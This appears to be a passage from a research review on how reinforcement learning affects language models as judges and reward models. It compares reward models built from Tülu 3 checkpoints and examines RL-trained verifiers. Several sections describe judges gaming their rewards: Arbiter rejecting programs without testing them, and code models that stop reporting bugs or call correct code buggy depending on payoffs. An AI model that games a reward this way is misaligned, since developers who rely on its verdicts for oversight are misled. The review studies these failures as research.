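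That criticism doesn't affect a separate experiment in *Artificial Hivemind* on how models rate answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs. They compared these judgments with scores from six reward models and four prompted judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to each answer. The models' scores tracked average human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

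A drop like this would appear even if the judges were equally good at rating every answer, because correlations fall when the answers are similar in quality. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings, and we choose answers whose ratings vary half as much, the correlation would fall to about 0.28 even if the judge's errors stayed the same size. Disagreement among the human raters also makes their averages less precise. A fairer test would measure how well one group of people's average ratings predict another group's on the same answers, and compare the judges with that.

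Jiang and colleagues didn't compare models before and after RL, so their experiment doesn't show whether RL makes judges worse at rating such answers. But it does suggest how a judge with narrow preferences could make the model it trains less varied. If a reward model prefers one of two equally good answers, RL can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in how often the trained model gives each answer.

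### Does a narrower writer become a narrower judge?

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) test this most directly in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. Each question described an everyday situation and two reasonable actions, one for each side. On new questions, the researchers tested which action the models chose by default, whether the models could follow either side when told to, and whether they could recognise which action matched a described side. Recognition is a simple form of judging, because the model has to assess an answer against a standard it may not favour.

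After SFT, the models chose the favoured side on nearly every question. They also became worse at following the other side and at recognising which action matched each side. When a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually also failed the recognition test on that question. Training only on recognition questions restored much of the models' ability to follow either side and mostly preserved their default choice. So a model can favour one view and still recognise the other, but one-sided training can weaken that recognition.

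Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 with RLHF and GPT-4.1 mini with DPO. Both methods made the models harder to steer towards the other side, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. However, the main recognition results come from SFT, so they show that one-sided training can narrow a judge, but not that RL is especially likely to do so.

The models may also have learned a habit of picking the favoured action, rather than lost knowledge. Training and the recognition test both used two-option questions, so a model with this habit might pick that action whatever the question asked. Some checkpoints could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing it. Further training weakened that ability too, so habit probably isn't the whole explanation. A judge with only the habit would still give bad verdicts, but changing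 the question format might improve them.

### When a narrow verdict is right

A loss of diversity isn't a fault when it comes from removing mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the lost variety had come from wrong programs. On IFEval, where many different responses can satisfy an instruction, 83% remained.

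The same distinction applies to verdicts. Suppose six of ten people accept a proof because they miss a subtle error, and a judge rejects it all ten times. The judge disagrees with the majority and doesn't reflect the split, but it is right every time, and reproducing the split would make it less accurate. A developer may also want a judge to apply one published rule consistently, even if people disagree about whether the rule is good.

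But the judge can still be wrong when a question has one right answer. On maths or code, a developer can run the judge several times on labelled solutions and compare how often its verdicts are unanimous when they are wrong and when they are right. If the two rates are close, repeating the judge gives little warning of errors. On questions where people reasonably disagree, the developer needs several human ratings per item, because a single majority label can't show whether the judge has missed the disagreement.

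## Do reward models built from RL-trained checkpoints perform worse?

Reward models built from RL-trained checkpoints perform about as well as those built from the checkpoint just before RL. In one comparison, scores fell by 4 points between SFT and the end of training, mostly during DPO, before RL began. In another comparison of the same checkpoints, average scores didn't fall.

### How developers fit a reward model

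A language model's output layer gives a probability to every possible next token. To build a reward model, a developer replaces that layer with a new one that outputs a single number, the score. The developer then trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, each labelled with the better answer. The standard method, called Bradley–Terry after the two statisticians who proposed it, turns the scores r_A and r_B into a probability:

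P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the preferred answer. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the model assigns an 82% probability to A being preferred. The loss is 0.20 if the label favours A and 1.70 if it favours B.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between answers' scores. Adding 5 points to every score wouldn't change them, so they don't reveal general leniency. Most tests of reward models check only which answer scores highest, so they don't measure calibration either. These experiments therefore test whether RL damages a model's knowledge of what makes an answer good in a way that retraining doesn't repair. They don't show how an RL-trained model behaves when someone prompts it to judge.

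The starting checkpoint can matter even when the preference data is the same. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. They scored single words as replies to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama reward model favoured words about achievement and freedom more than the Gemma one did, and words about love and relationships less.

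With 77,000 preference pairs, this gap narrowed only during the first third of training. About 100,000 pairs closed most of it, but a similar gap between Qwen and the other two families remained. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which may preserve more of the starting model than full fine-tuning does. The differences come from pre-training, not RL, but they show that a reward model can keep leanings that didn't come from its preference data.

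### Two tests of the same checkpoints

Both direct comparisons use the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, with its published checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 examples rated by people, and tested them on RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs of answers in four categories. The Chat Hard category has subtler pairs than Chat, such as pairs where one answer is fluent but misses the instruction. The Reasoning category is mostly about code.

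They fitted each checkpoint in two ways. One was Bradley–Terry. In the other, regression, the model predicts people's ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and a weighted sum of the predictions gives the score. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the better answer scored higher:

| Method and starting checkpoint | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
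| Regression, base model | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Regression, SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Regression, DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Regression, RLVR | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Bradley–Terry, SFT | 65.4 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 69.1 | 62.1 |
| Bradley–Terry, DPO | 76.5 | 41.9 | 58.5 | 57.5 | 58.6 |
| Bradley–Terry, RLVR | 78.5 | 38.6 | 58.2 | 59.7 | 58.8 |

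Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that post-training helps overall, but that the steps after SFT lower performance in every category. With regression training, the DPO and RLVR checkpoints both score below the SFT checkpoint in every category, although safety scores rise slightly from DPO to RLVR. With Bradley–Terry training, however, Chat scores rise by 13 points after SFT. The researchers found Bradley–Terry training unstable and prone to overfitting, so the regression results are more reliable.

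*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts. On most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three others, so guessing would score 25%. The Focus domain tests whether the reward model can spot answers that drift off topic. The Ties domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

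They trained their reward models with Bradley–Terry on the Tülu preference data (270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o) combined with Skywork (80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets).

| Starting checkpoint | Factuality | Instruction following | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| SFT | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
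| DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| RLVR | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |

Malik and colleagues point out that most domains improved after SFT while safety fell. They suggest that the reward models inherited these changes from their starting checkpoints. Focus also fell, by slightly more than safety.

Safety scores fell between SFT and RLVR only when the researchers combined the Tülu and Skywork preference data. They rose from 81.1 to 81.8 with Tülu alone and from 88.0 to 89.3 with Skywork alone. If the checkpoints had caused the loss, it should have appeared with each dataset, so lasting damage to safety judgement is an unlikely explanation.

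### Was it DPO or RLVR?

RLVR is the only RL stage in Tülu 3, so the fairest measure of RL's effect is the change from the DPO checkpoint to the RLVR checkpoint. The table shows how much each stage changed reward-model scores, in points. The last two columns give Ahrabian and colleagues' results on Chat Hard and Malik and colleagues' results on Focus, the *RewardBench 2* subset designed to improve on Chat Hard.

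| Experiment | Average: DPO | Average: RLVR | Chat Hard or Focus: DPO | Chat Hard or Focus: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrabian and colleagues, regression | −2.6 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −3.5 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues, Bradley–Terry | −3.5 | +0.2 | −12.0 | −3.3 |
| Malik and colleagues, Tülu data | −1.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Malik and colleagues, Skywork data | −0.7 | −0.8 | −4.4 | −3.0 |
| Malik and colleagues, both datasets | +0.5 | 0.0 | −3.4 | −0.7 |

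RLVR had no consistent effect on the averages. In the experiment with both datasets, it changed the number of correct choices by only two to six in each of the five domains scored by plain accuracy. DPO lowered the average in four of the five experiments, so it is the more likely cause of any harm.

The most consistent sign of harm from RLVR is in the last column, where scores fell in four of the five experiments. RLVR might make a reward model slightly worse at noticing that a fluent answer doesn't address the question. This is only a possibility, because one of many categories could show such a pattern by chance, and all five experiments start from the same two checkpoints. A developer building on an RL-trained checkpoint should still test for it.

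None of this covers RLHF, since Tülu 3 had no RL stage with a learned reward model.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The choice of benchmark probably explains part of the disagreement. Malik and colleagues ran two of their reward models on both *RewardBench 2* and the older RewardBench. The model built from the RLVR checkpoint scored higher than the one built from the SFT checkpoint on *RewardBench 2* (68.7 to 67.9), but lower on RewardBench (83.7 to 85.9). The two models used different learning rates and numbers of training passes, so this isn't a clean comparison of checkpoints, but it shows that the ranking can depend on the benchmark.

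The amount of preference data may matter too. When the starting checkpoint changed from SFT to RLVR, the average score changed by −4.0 points with about 10,000 examples (regression on HelpSteer2), −1.5 with 80,000, −1.0 with 270,000 and +0.5 with 350,000. We would expect this order if more preference data gradually overrode the starting checkpoint's tendencies. However, the datasets also differ in content, and the largest drop comes from a different benchmark. The DPO checkpoint had also been trained on the Tülu comparisons, so they were not new to the later checkpoints.

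Small differences between checkpoints are hard to interpret because they may come from tuning. Ahrabian and colleagues searched for the best learning rate separately for each checkpoint. Malik and colleagues reported the best run for each combination of checkpoint and data, but did most of their searching on the SFT checkpoint, which gave it more chances to get a high score. The later checkpoints still matched the SFT checkpoint on the combined data, which strengthens the case that they are no worse.

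The training settings mattered far more than the checkpoint. With the Tülu data, reward models built from the SFT checkpoint scored from 49.8 to 63.5, depending on the learning rate and the number of passes. Runs with the same listed settings differed by about a point (60.0 and 59.1, for example), so a half-point difference between checkpoints is not meaningful.

Ahrabian and colleagues don't mention repeated runs. With about 3,000 test pairs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of roughly 1 point, before counting any variation between training runs, so their 1.4-point drop from RLVR could easily be chance. The full 4-point drop from SFT is harder to dismiss as chance, but a second run could still change it noticeably.

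### Does the difference matter in use?

The starting checkpoint made little difference when Malik and colleagues used the same two reward models to train the Tülu SFT model with PPO. The trained model's average score on nine tasks rose from 54.1 to 59.8 with the reward model built from the RLVR checkpoint, and to 60.4 with the one built from the SFT checkpoint. When picking the best of 16 answers, the RLVR-based reward model scored 52.4 and the SFT-based one scored 53.8. The SFT-based reward model was slightly better at both, but with only one pair of runs, which used different settings, we can't tell whether the checkpoint was the cause.

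Matching the reward model to the model being trained mattered much more. A reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9 on *RewardBench 2*, but using it for PPO raised the Tülu model's average only to 54.5. A developer therefore has less reason to worry about whether the starting checkpoint has had RL than about whether it comes from the same line of post-training as the model being trained.

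### Why might RLVR leave so little trace?

One reason may be that RL changes few of a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared published checkpoints, including Tülu 3's, and found that 68.5–96.0% of the weights stayed the same after RL, compared with only 6–15% after SFT. The paper counts DPO as RL, though, so sparse changes can't explain why DPO seemed to do more harm than RLVR. Changing a small share of the weights can also have a large effect on behaviour.

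Experiments on embedding models give more direct evidence, because developers build them in a similar way to reward models. They remove a model's output layer and retrain the model to produce embeddings. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to four starting models and to a version of each with added RLVR. Both models in a pair were retrained with the same recipe, which was repeated with three random seeds. Across three benchmarks, RLVR changed the average score by at most 0.67 points.

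Chan and colleagues also examined the models' internal states before this retraining. RLVR changed which texts' states were closest to one another but preserved their overall layout. A linear classifier fitted to the original model's states still worked on the RLVR model's. A reward model's score is also a linear function of the model's final state, so the same information should remain available to it. However, recognising that two texts have similar meanings is much easier than recognising that one contains a subtle error.

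Some traits do survive retraining. When Malik and colleagues had reward models from different families rank answers by eight language models, the reward models tended to rank their own family's answers slightly higher than other reward models did, whichever preference data they were trained on. The analysis grouped all the Tülu checkpoints together, so it doesn't show whether RL strengthens this preference.

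### Newer models

No one appears to have published a replication on newer checkpoints, although the models described in *Olmo 3* (2025) would allow one. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) used their public 7-billion-parameter checkpoints from each stage of post-training and found that the factual accuracy of the models' own answers improved further after RLVR. That experiment did not test how well the checkpoints would work as reward models.

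The closest recent evidence is in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models. It compares reward models trained on 82,000 preference pairs and tested on RewardBench. The one built from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 93.2, while the one built from Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, scored 91.7 with its reasoning mode off and 46.4 with it on. The report suggests that Qwen3 did worse because its training focused on tasks such as maths and code rather than on human preferences.

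This comparison can't show that RL harms reward models, because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had also gone through RL, while Alibaba trained Qwen3-14B to imitate larger models. The two also had different pre-training. Qwen3's two modes use the same checkpoint with different chat formats, yet their scores were 45 points apart, and the lower score, 46.4, is worse than guessing. Anyone comparing checkpoints therefore needs to make sure that the format suits each of them.

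A good replication on Olmo 3 would search the same range of settings for every checkpoint, repeat each run with several seeds, and use preference data that none of the checkpoints had seen. Varying the amount of that data would show whether any harm from RL disappears with more retraining. Testing on both versions of RewardBench would show whether the losses on Chat Hard and Focus are real.

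## What happens when RL trains the judging itself?

RL usually makes a model a more accurate judge when the reward depends on its verdicts, and it does better than SFT in most comparisons. But the judge learns to do whatever gets the most reward, and sometimes that means giving the same verdict almost every time. Whether this happens depends largely on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions in the training set and on the size of the reward for each verdict.

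### How the training works

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained judges to find the one correct program in a list. They used small coding models to generate solutions to competition problems, ran every solution on test cases, and built 50,000 lists of two to five programs in which exactly one passed every test. The judges had to identify that program by reading the code, without running it.

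For each list, the judge wrote 16 critiques, each ending with the number of the program it picked. A critique received a reward of 1 for the right program, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the required format. GRPO then raised the probability of critiques whose reward was above the average of the 16 and lowered the probability of the others.

Nobody grades the critiques themselves. One that picks the right program for a bad reason earns as much as one with a sound argument.

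SFT, by contrast, needs critiques to copy. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recipe for training a judge that compares answers to science questions with a reference answer. Larger models write the critiques, the researchers filter out bad and long-winded ones, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the rest. The researchers then add RL because they expect a model trained only by SFT to overfit. After both stages, their 8-billion-parameter judge scored 86.3% on their benchmark, compared with 84.9% for GPT-5, though its training examples came from the same pipeline as the test.

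RL needs only a label for each solution, which is often easier to get than a good critique. It also trains the judge on its own mistakes, which a filtered set of good critiques leaves out. But it takes more computing time, because the judge has to write many critiques for every label.

### Does RL beat SFT?

*Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train FlexiVe, a 14-billion-parameter verifier that identifies the first wrong step in a solution or reports that there is none. On two sets of maths solutions, FlexiVe, trained on 1,526 problems, found errors more accurately than a verifier trained by SFT on 10,000 reasoning paths.

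This comparison doesn't show that RL needs less data, because the two training sets had different sources. The SFT verifier learned from long solutions written by a reasoning model and labelled by a language model. Many of the test solutions came from weaker models and were much shorter, and Zhong and colleagues blame this mismatch for the SFT verifier's poor results. RL also used more data than the figure of 1,526 suggests, because FlexiVe wrote 14 judgments per problem, or about 21,000 in a single pass through the data.

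*Aletheia* offers a fairer comparison, since every method drew on the same problems and made the same number of updates to the model. Venkatkrishna and colleagues started from full GRPO and removed one ingredient at a time:

- To remove long reasoning, they trained ordinary chat models that write short critiques.
- To remove negative examples, they had the judge sample new critiques but learn only from those with the right verdict. This amounts to SFT on the judge's own successes.
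- To remove fresh data, they used DPO on a fixed set of good and bad critiques collected in advance.

The table shows how often the judges picked the correct program, averaged over four test sets. Guessing would score 32.1%. The last column is the cost of one training step for the largest judge.

| Training | 1.5B | 14B | Cost per step, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRPO | 44.4% | 80.5% | $37 |
| No long reasoning | 35.4% | 54.3% | $9 |
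| No negative examples | 32.3% | about 68% | $13 |
| No fresh data | 21.1% | 73.9% | $7 |

Fresh data mattered most for the smallest judge. Without it, the judge scored below chance, largely because only 43% of its outputs contained a readable verdict. At 14 billion parameters, DPO came within 7 points of full GRPO at about a fifth of the cost.

Long reasoning mattered most for the largest judge, but the chat models in that comparison were also a different starting point, and their critiques could run to only 4,096 tokens, compared with 16,384 for full GRPO. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues gave the reasoning model the same 4,096-token limit, its lead shrank from 26 points to 8, so most of the benefit came from training with more room to reason.

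The row without negative examples comes closest to comparing RL with SFT. Full GRPO beat it by about 12.6 points on average, so learning from wrong verdicts helped considerably. But the advantage almost vanished on the hardest test set, where the wrong programs passed 70–90% of their test cases. On that set, the largest judge scored 66.8% with full GRPO, 65.2% without negative examples and 67.6% without fresh data. RL helped much less with the subtle errors that developers most need a judge to catch. Venkatkrishna and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs with different random seeds, so differences of a point or two mean little.

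The judges were still useful in practice. The researchers had 21 of them choose among 16 attempts at each of 1,055 coding problems. Choosing at random would solve 15.6% of the problems, the best judge's choices solved 24.8%, and perfect choices would have solved 26.2%.

### Judges without a teacher

Judges can be trained with RL without first copying a stronger judge. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained judges that can run Python code, for example to count the words in a poem instead of guessing. A verdict earned the full reward of 1 only if it was correct, the format was valid and the code ran without errors. A correct verdict that failed one of the other two conditions earned 0.1.

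One version, TIR-Judge-Distill, was trained with SFT on about 10,000 critiques by Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, then with RL. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, had no teacher model. Both used the same 26,000 preference examples for RL. The table shows how often each version picked the better of two answers, both on PPE Correctness, a set of reasoning and instruction-following tests, and on average across six benchmarks including PPE. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

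| Judge | PPE, 4B | Six benchmarks, 4B | PPE, 8B | Six benchmarks, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 with code, no judge training | 60.8% | 62.2% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
| TIR-Judge-Distill | 71.3% | 75.2% | 73.0% | 76.7% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | 76.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.5% |

The two versions were about equal overall, though the one without a teacher was clearly better on PPE. Its training combined RL with fine-tuning. Between rounds of RL, Xu and colleagues went back to the original model and fine-tuned it on the judge's own successful critiques, preferring those with few uses of code. Repeating these rounds took more training time than training the version with a teacher. Fine-tuning on successful critiques without RL raised accuracy only modestly, which agrees with *Aletheia*.

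Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, report an even larger advantage for RL. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge whether mathematical statements were true or false. After GRPO, the model was 27.5 points more likely to call a false statement false than to call a true one false. After SFT on the same statements, the gap was only about 5 points. But the SFT figure is approximate, because the researchers lost the original results and reconstructed them from old logs. Their SFT also taught the model only verdicts, without critiques.

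Xie and colleagues found the opposite when their model answered without reasoning first. SFT made it better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while GRPO on the same data barely helped. The results are compatible if RL helps mainly by improving the reasoning before a verdict. A judge that answers immediately has no reasoning to improve, and the correctness labels are already the outputs it needs to learn.

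### Learning the majority verdict

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter judge of competition programs that can write and run its own tests. In a trial run that rewarded Arbiter only for the right verdict, its training reward rose, but its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Its average number of tool uses per program fell from 4.9 to less than one. Arbiter had apparently learned to reject programs without testing them, which was the right verdict for 85% of its 20,000 training programs.

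Running tests can stop increasing a judge's average reward when most of the training programs are incorrect. Suppose 15% of the programs are correct, and a few quick tests would sort them into two groups, one in which 5% are correct and one in which 35% are. The best verdict for both groups is "wrong", so a judge earns the same average reward, 0.85, whether or not it runs the tests. If half the training programs were correct, the same test results would imply a 23% or a 75% chance of being correct. The best verdict would then depend on the results, and running the tests would raise the average reward from 0.50 to 0.76.

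GRPO can also make the habit hard to break, because the judge learns nothing from a program once all its critiques of that program give the same verdict. Chen and colleagues avoided the incentive by training verifiers on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.

Deng and colleagues kept their unbalanced data but changed the reward. Rejecting a wrong program now earned only 0.05 by itself. Arbiter earned up to 0.15 more for supplying working code that generated a legal input, and another 0.75 if the program failed on that input. Naming the right type of failure brought the total to 1. Rejecting every program without evidence would earn about 0.04 on average, down from 0.85.

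With this reward, training raised Arbiter's accuracy on programs from the 2026 USACO contests from 71.4% to 87.4%. Across those contests and a second benchmark, it found working counterexamples for 62.7% of wrong programs, up from 40.6% before training. Rewarding evidence also seems to have encouraged sound explanations, although the reward did not depend on them. Three programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's explanations and found 83% correct. Among the explanations they checked, Arbiter's counterexamples worked for 72% of the correct ones and only 10% of the incorrect or vague ones.

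The new reward has a weakness of its own, because accepting a program requires no evidence. Suppose there is good reason to think a program is 75% likely to be wrong, but Arbiter can't find an input that breaks it. Accepting the program earns 0.25 on average, while rejecting it with a legal input that doesn't break it earns about 0.15. The reward therefore favours accepting a program that is probably wrong.

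Deng and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong program that Arbiter accepted, but left it out of the final version. Their published rates for the harder contest problems imply that the penalty reduced false acceptances from 46 to 31 out of 420 wrong programs, but also reduced correct acceptances from 161 to 132 out of 210 correct programs. A developer might prefer the stricter judge for approving code for release, but perhaps not for choosing among many attempts.

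### When one verdict pays more

Unequal rewards can distort verdicts even when the classes are balanced. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, to say whether short Python functions were correct. Half the functions were correct, and the other half contained one deliberate error. A model that answered "buggy" received a reward of r if it also supplied an input that exposed the error, and nothing otherwise. A model that answered "correct" always received b, even if the function was buggy. The researchers chose this flawed reward on purpose, to imitate bugs that a developer's tests miss.

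A model therefore earns b for calling a buggy function correct. It earns pr on average for reporting the bug, where p is the chance that its input works. At the start, p was about 0.7 for both models. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that the models would stop reporting bugs if pr/b stayed below 1. The results at the end of training are below. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the published rates, is the average of the two shares before it.

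| pr/b | Qwen: bugs reported | Qwen: correct code accepted | Qwen: balanced accuracy | Phi: bugs reported | Phi: correct code accepted | Phi: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 66% | 80% | 73% | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 3% | 100% | 51.5% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% | 49% | 94% | 71.5% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

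At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct functions buggy. The payoffs mostly determined which kind of mistake the models made. RL hardly improved their ability to tell correct code from buggy code (last column for each model). Even at the best ratio, balanced accuracy rose by only about 3 points, close to the sampling error.

Expected reward explains much of this. If a function has a probability w of being buggy, answering "buggy" gives an average reward of w × pr and answering "correct" gives b, so reporting a bug has the higher expected reward when w is above b/(pr). That cut-off is 80% at a ratio of 1.25, 50% at a ratio of 2 and 33% at a ratio of 3. A ratio of 2 has the same cut-off as an ordinary 0/1 reward, and at that ratio the models accepted about as much correct code as before RL.

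Bottman and Oblomkov give a different explanation. An update that makes a model call one function buggy also makes it more likely to call other functions buggy, including correct ones. From the models' gradients, they estimated that this spillover would start to outweigh the training on correct functions at a ratio of about 2.2. In the runs at a ratio of 3, acceptance of correct code dropped to 13% for Qwen and 30% for Phi within 40 steps, then partly recovered. A fixed cut-off wouldn't predict this drop and partial recovery, so spillover probably contributed. However, they ran each code experiment only once and tested no ratio between 2 and 3.

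Class balance had an even stronger effect. After 30 steps of training on buggy functions alone, at a ratio of 1.25, Qwen reported every bug and accepted none of the correct functions.

Checking the model's evidence also helped keep its verdicts honest. On a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a reward that depended on a check of the model's evidence with one given at random at the same average rate. In nine pairs of runs with pr/b below 1, the model stopped giving the honest verdict in every random-reward run but kept giving it in five of the checked runs, because its evidence improved enough to make the honest verdict the better-rewarded choice. They also found it useful to start with a high reward for honest verdicts and lower it once the model had become better at supplying evidence.

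### Did RL make a judge reject more true statements?

Bottman and Oblomkov compare their results at high ratios with a result from *Euston*, in which the share of true statements that another model called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. Cheng and colleagues wanted to reduce mathematical sycophancy, the tendency of models to "prove" false statements when asked. They trained on 3,026 pairs, each containing a true statement from a research paper and a corrupted version of it. The reward was 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, so both the classes and the payoffs were balanced.

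The rise is real but misleading, because the original model often ran out of space before it reached a verdict. The full breakdown on 200 true and 200 false statements, worked out from the published rates, is:

| Outcome | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| True statements called true | 21.0% | 48.5% |
| True statements called false | 38.5% | 51.5% |
| True statements with no verdict | 40.5% | 0% |
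| False statements called false | 38.0% | 79.0% |
| False statements called true | 26.5% | 20.5% |
| False statements with no verdict | 35.5% | 0.5% |

Among the true statements on which the model reached a verdict, the share it called false fell from 65% to 51.5% after RL. The comparison isn't perfect, because the statements the original model finished judging may have been easier. But the figures don't show that RL made the model more likely to reject a true statement once it reached a verdict.

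The trained model still answers "false" far too often, doing so for about 65% of a test set in which half the statements are true. Cheng and colleagues point out that if 1% of the statements in a collection were wrong, only about 1.5% of the model's "false" answers would be correct. A model can therefore remain biased after balanced training, and even a moderate bias can make it useless for finding rare errors.

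Training the judge also affected its ability to solve problems. In an earlier version, trained on fewer statements, accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 69% to 40%. The final version scored 65%, which isn't significantly lower than the original model's 69% on a test of 30 problems. Chen and colleagues found that learning to verify could teach a model to solve problems, so the effect evidently depends on the training data or the particular run.

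Bottman and Oblomkov also cite *PreciseCoder* (2026), which reports that RL for debugging can teach models to hallucinate bugs in correct code when the reward depends only on unit tests.

### Can a trained judge express doubt?

A 0/1 reward for verdicts encourages overconfidence. A calibrated reward, such as the one in *Narrow Decision Models*, avoids this and would also weaken the incentive to ignore evidence. In the earlier example, 15% of programs are correct, and quick tests sort them into groups that are 5% and 35% correct. Under a Brier reward, a judge that gives every program a 15% chance of being correct has an average loss of 0.128, while one that runs the tests and reports 5% or 35% has an average loss of 0.108. Running the tests therefore improves the judge's reward, even though the results would never change its verdict. The difference is small, so a developer might still need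 to balance the classes or make testing easier.

*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a verifier trained with GRPO to compare two solutions, explain its assessment and give confidence scores. The paper reports that the verifier can recognise when both solutions are wrong in the same way, which majority voting misses. This is useful in a judge because a forced choice between two answers can't show that both are bad.

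Developers can also estimate a judge's confidence without retraining it. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, to predict whether a verdict is right. The probes' estimates were better calibrated than the judges' stated confidence or the agreement among repeated verdicts, and they took about a tenth of the computing power. The estimates were too low on easier tests.

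A probe may work even after RL has ruined a model's verdicts. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task, the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. They fitted a probe before RL and applied it to ten models that had learned to answer "yes" almost every time. The probe still separated "yes" cases from "no" cases with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original cut-off it misclassified 55–98% of the "no" cases. So the models had kept the relevant information, and a developer with some labelled examples could set a new cut-off. The task was artificial and the model had only 3 billion parameters, so probes might recover less from a judge of long proofs.

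Cheng and colleagues suggest that their model also learned to recognise when it knows the answer. They looked at pairs containing a true statement and its corrupted version. The model gave the two statements different verdicts in 41% of pairs, and both verdicts were correct in 84% of those. This isn't good evidence of self-knowledge, because two independent verdicts with the model's ordinary error rates would differ in about 49% of pairs and both be correct in 78% of those. With only 82 pairs, the gap between 78% and 84% could easily be chance.

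### Judging newer solvers

Developers may use a judge on solutions from newer models than the ones that produced its training data. *Aletheia* tested one version of this shift by training judges on programs from models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, then testing them on programs from models in the same families with 27 to 70 billion. With full GRPO, the largest judge's accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 83.7%.

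That is encouraging, but Venkatkrishna and colleagues left out wrong programs that passed more than half their test cases, which are much of what makes strong solvers hard to judge. When they kept the weaker solvers but used wrong programs that passed 70–90% of the tests, the same judge's accuracy fell to 66.8%. A newer solver would probably produce more of these near-misses, so the smaller drop likely understates how quickly a judge goes out of date.

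Arbiter's error rate also depended heavily on the solver. When Deng and colleagues used it to help two models revise their programs, it accepted 9.7% of the wrong programs by GPT-OSS-120B but only 2.7% of those by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Arbiter was built from that Qwen model, so it might have been expected to share its mistakes. But GPT-OSS was the stronger solver, with 69% of its programs correct compared with 46%, so its remaining errors were probably harder to find. Both models had also revised their programs using Arbiter's feedback, which tends to leave behind the errors Arbiter can't detect.

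*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) examined whether maths judges trained with SFT and DPO go out of date. Most of them had difficulty with solutions from newer, stronger models, while adapting to older models' solutions was easier. Judges that kept training as new solutions became available balanced old and new solvers better than judges trained only on one or the other. The paper didn't test judges trained with RL. These might last longer if RL improves their reasoning, or go out of date just as fast if it teaches them to look for the typical mistakes of one generation of solvers.

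## Are RL-trained judges impartial enough for oversight?

RL-trained judges aren't yet impartial enough to oversee other models without independent checks, though there is little evidence that RL causes their bias. Irrelevant remarks change some of their verdicts, but less often than they do for many weaker judges. The danger is greater when a judge's verdicts are used to train another model, because that model can learn to produce the kinds of outputs the judge gets wrong, even if they were rare when the developer tested the judge.

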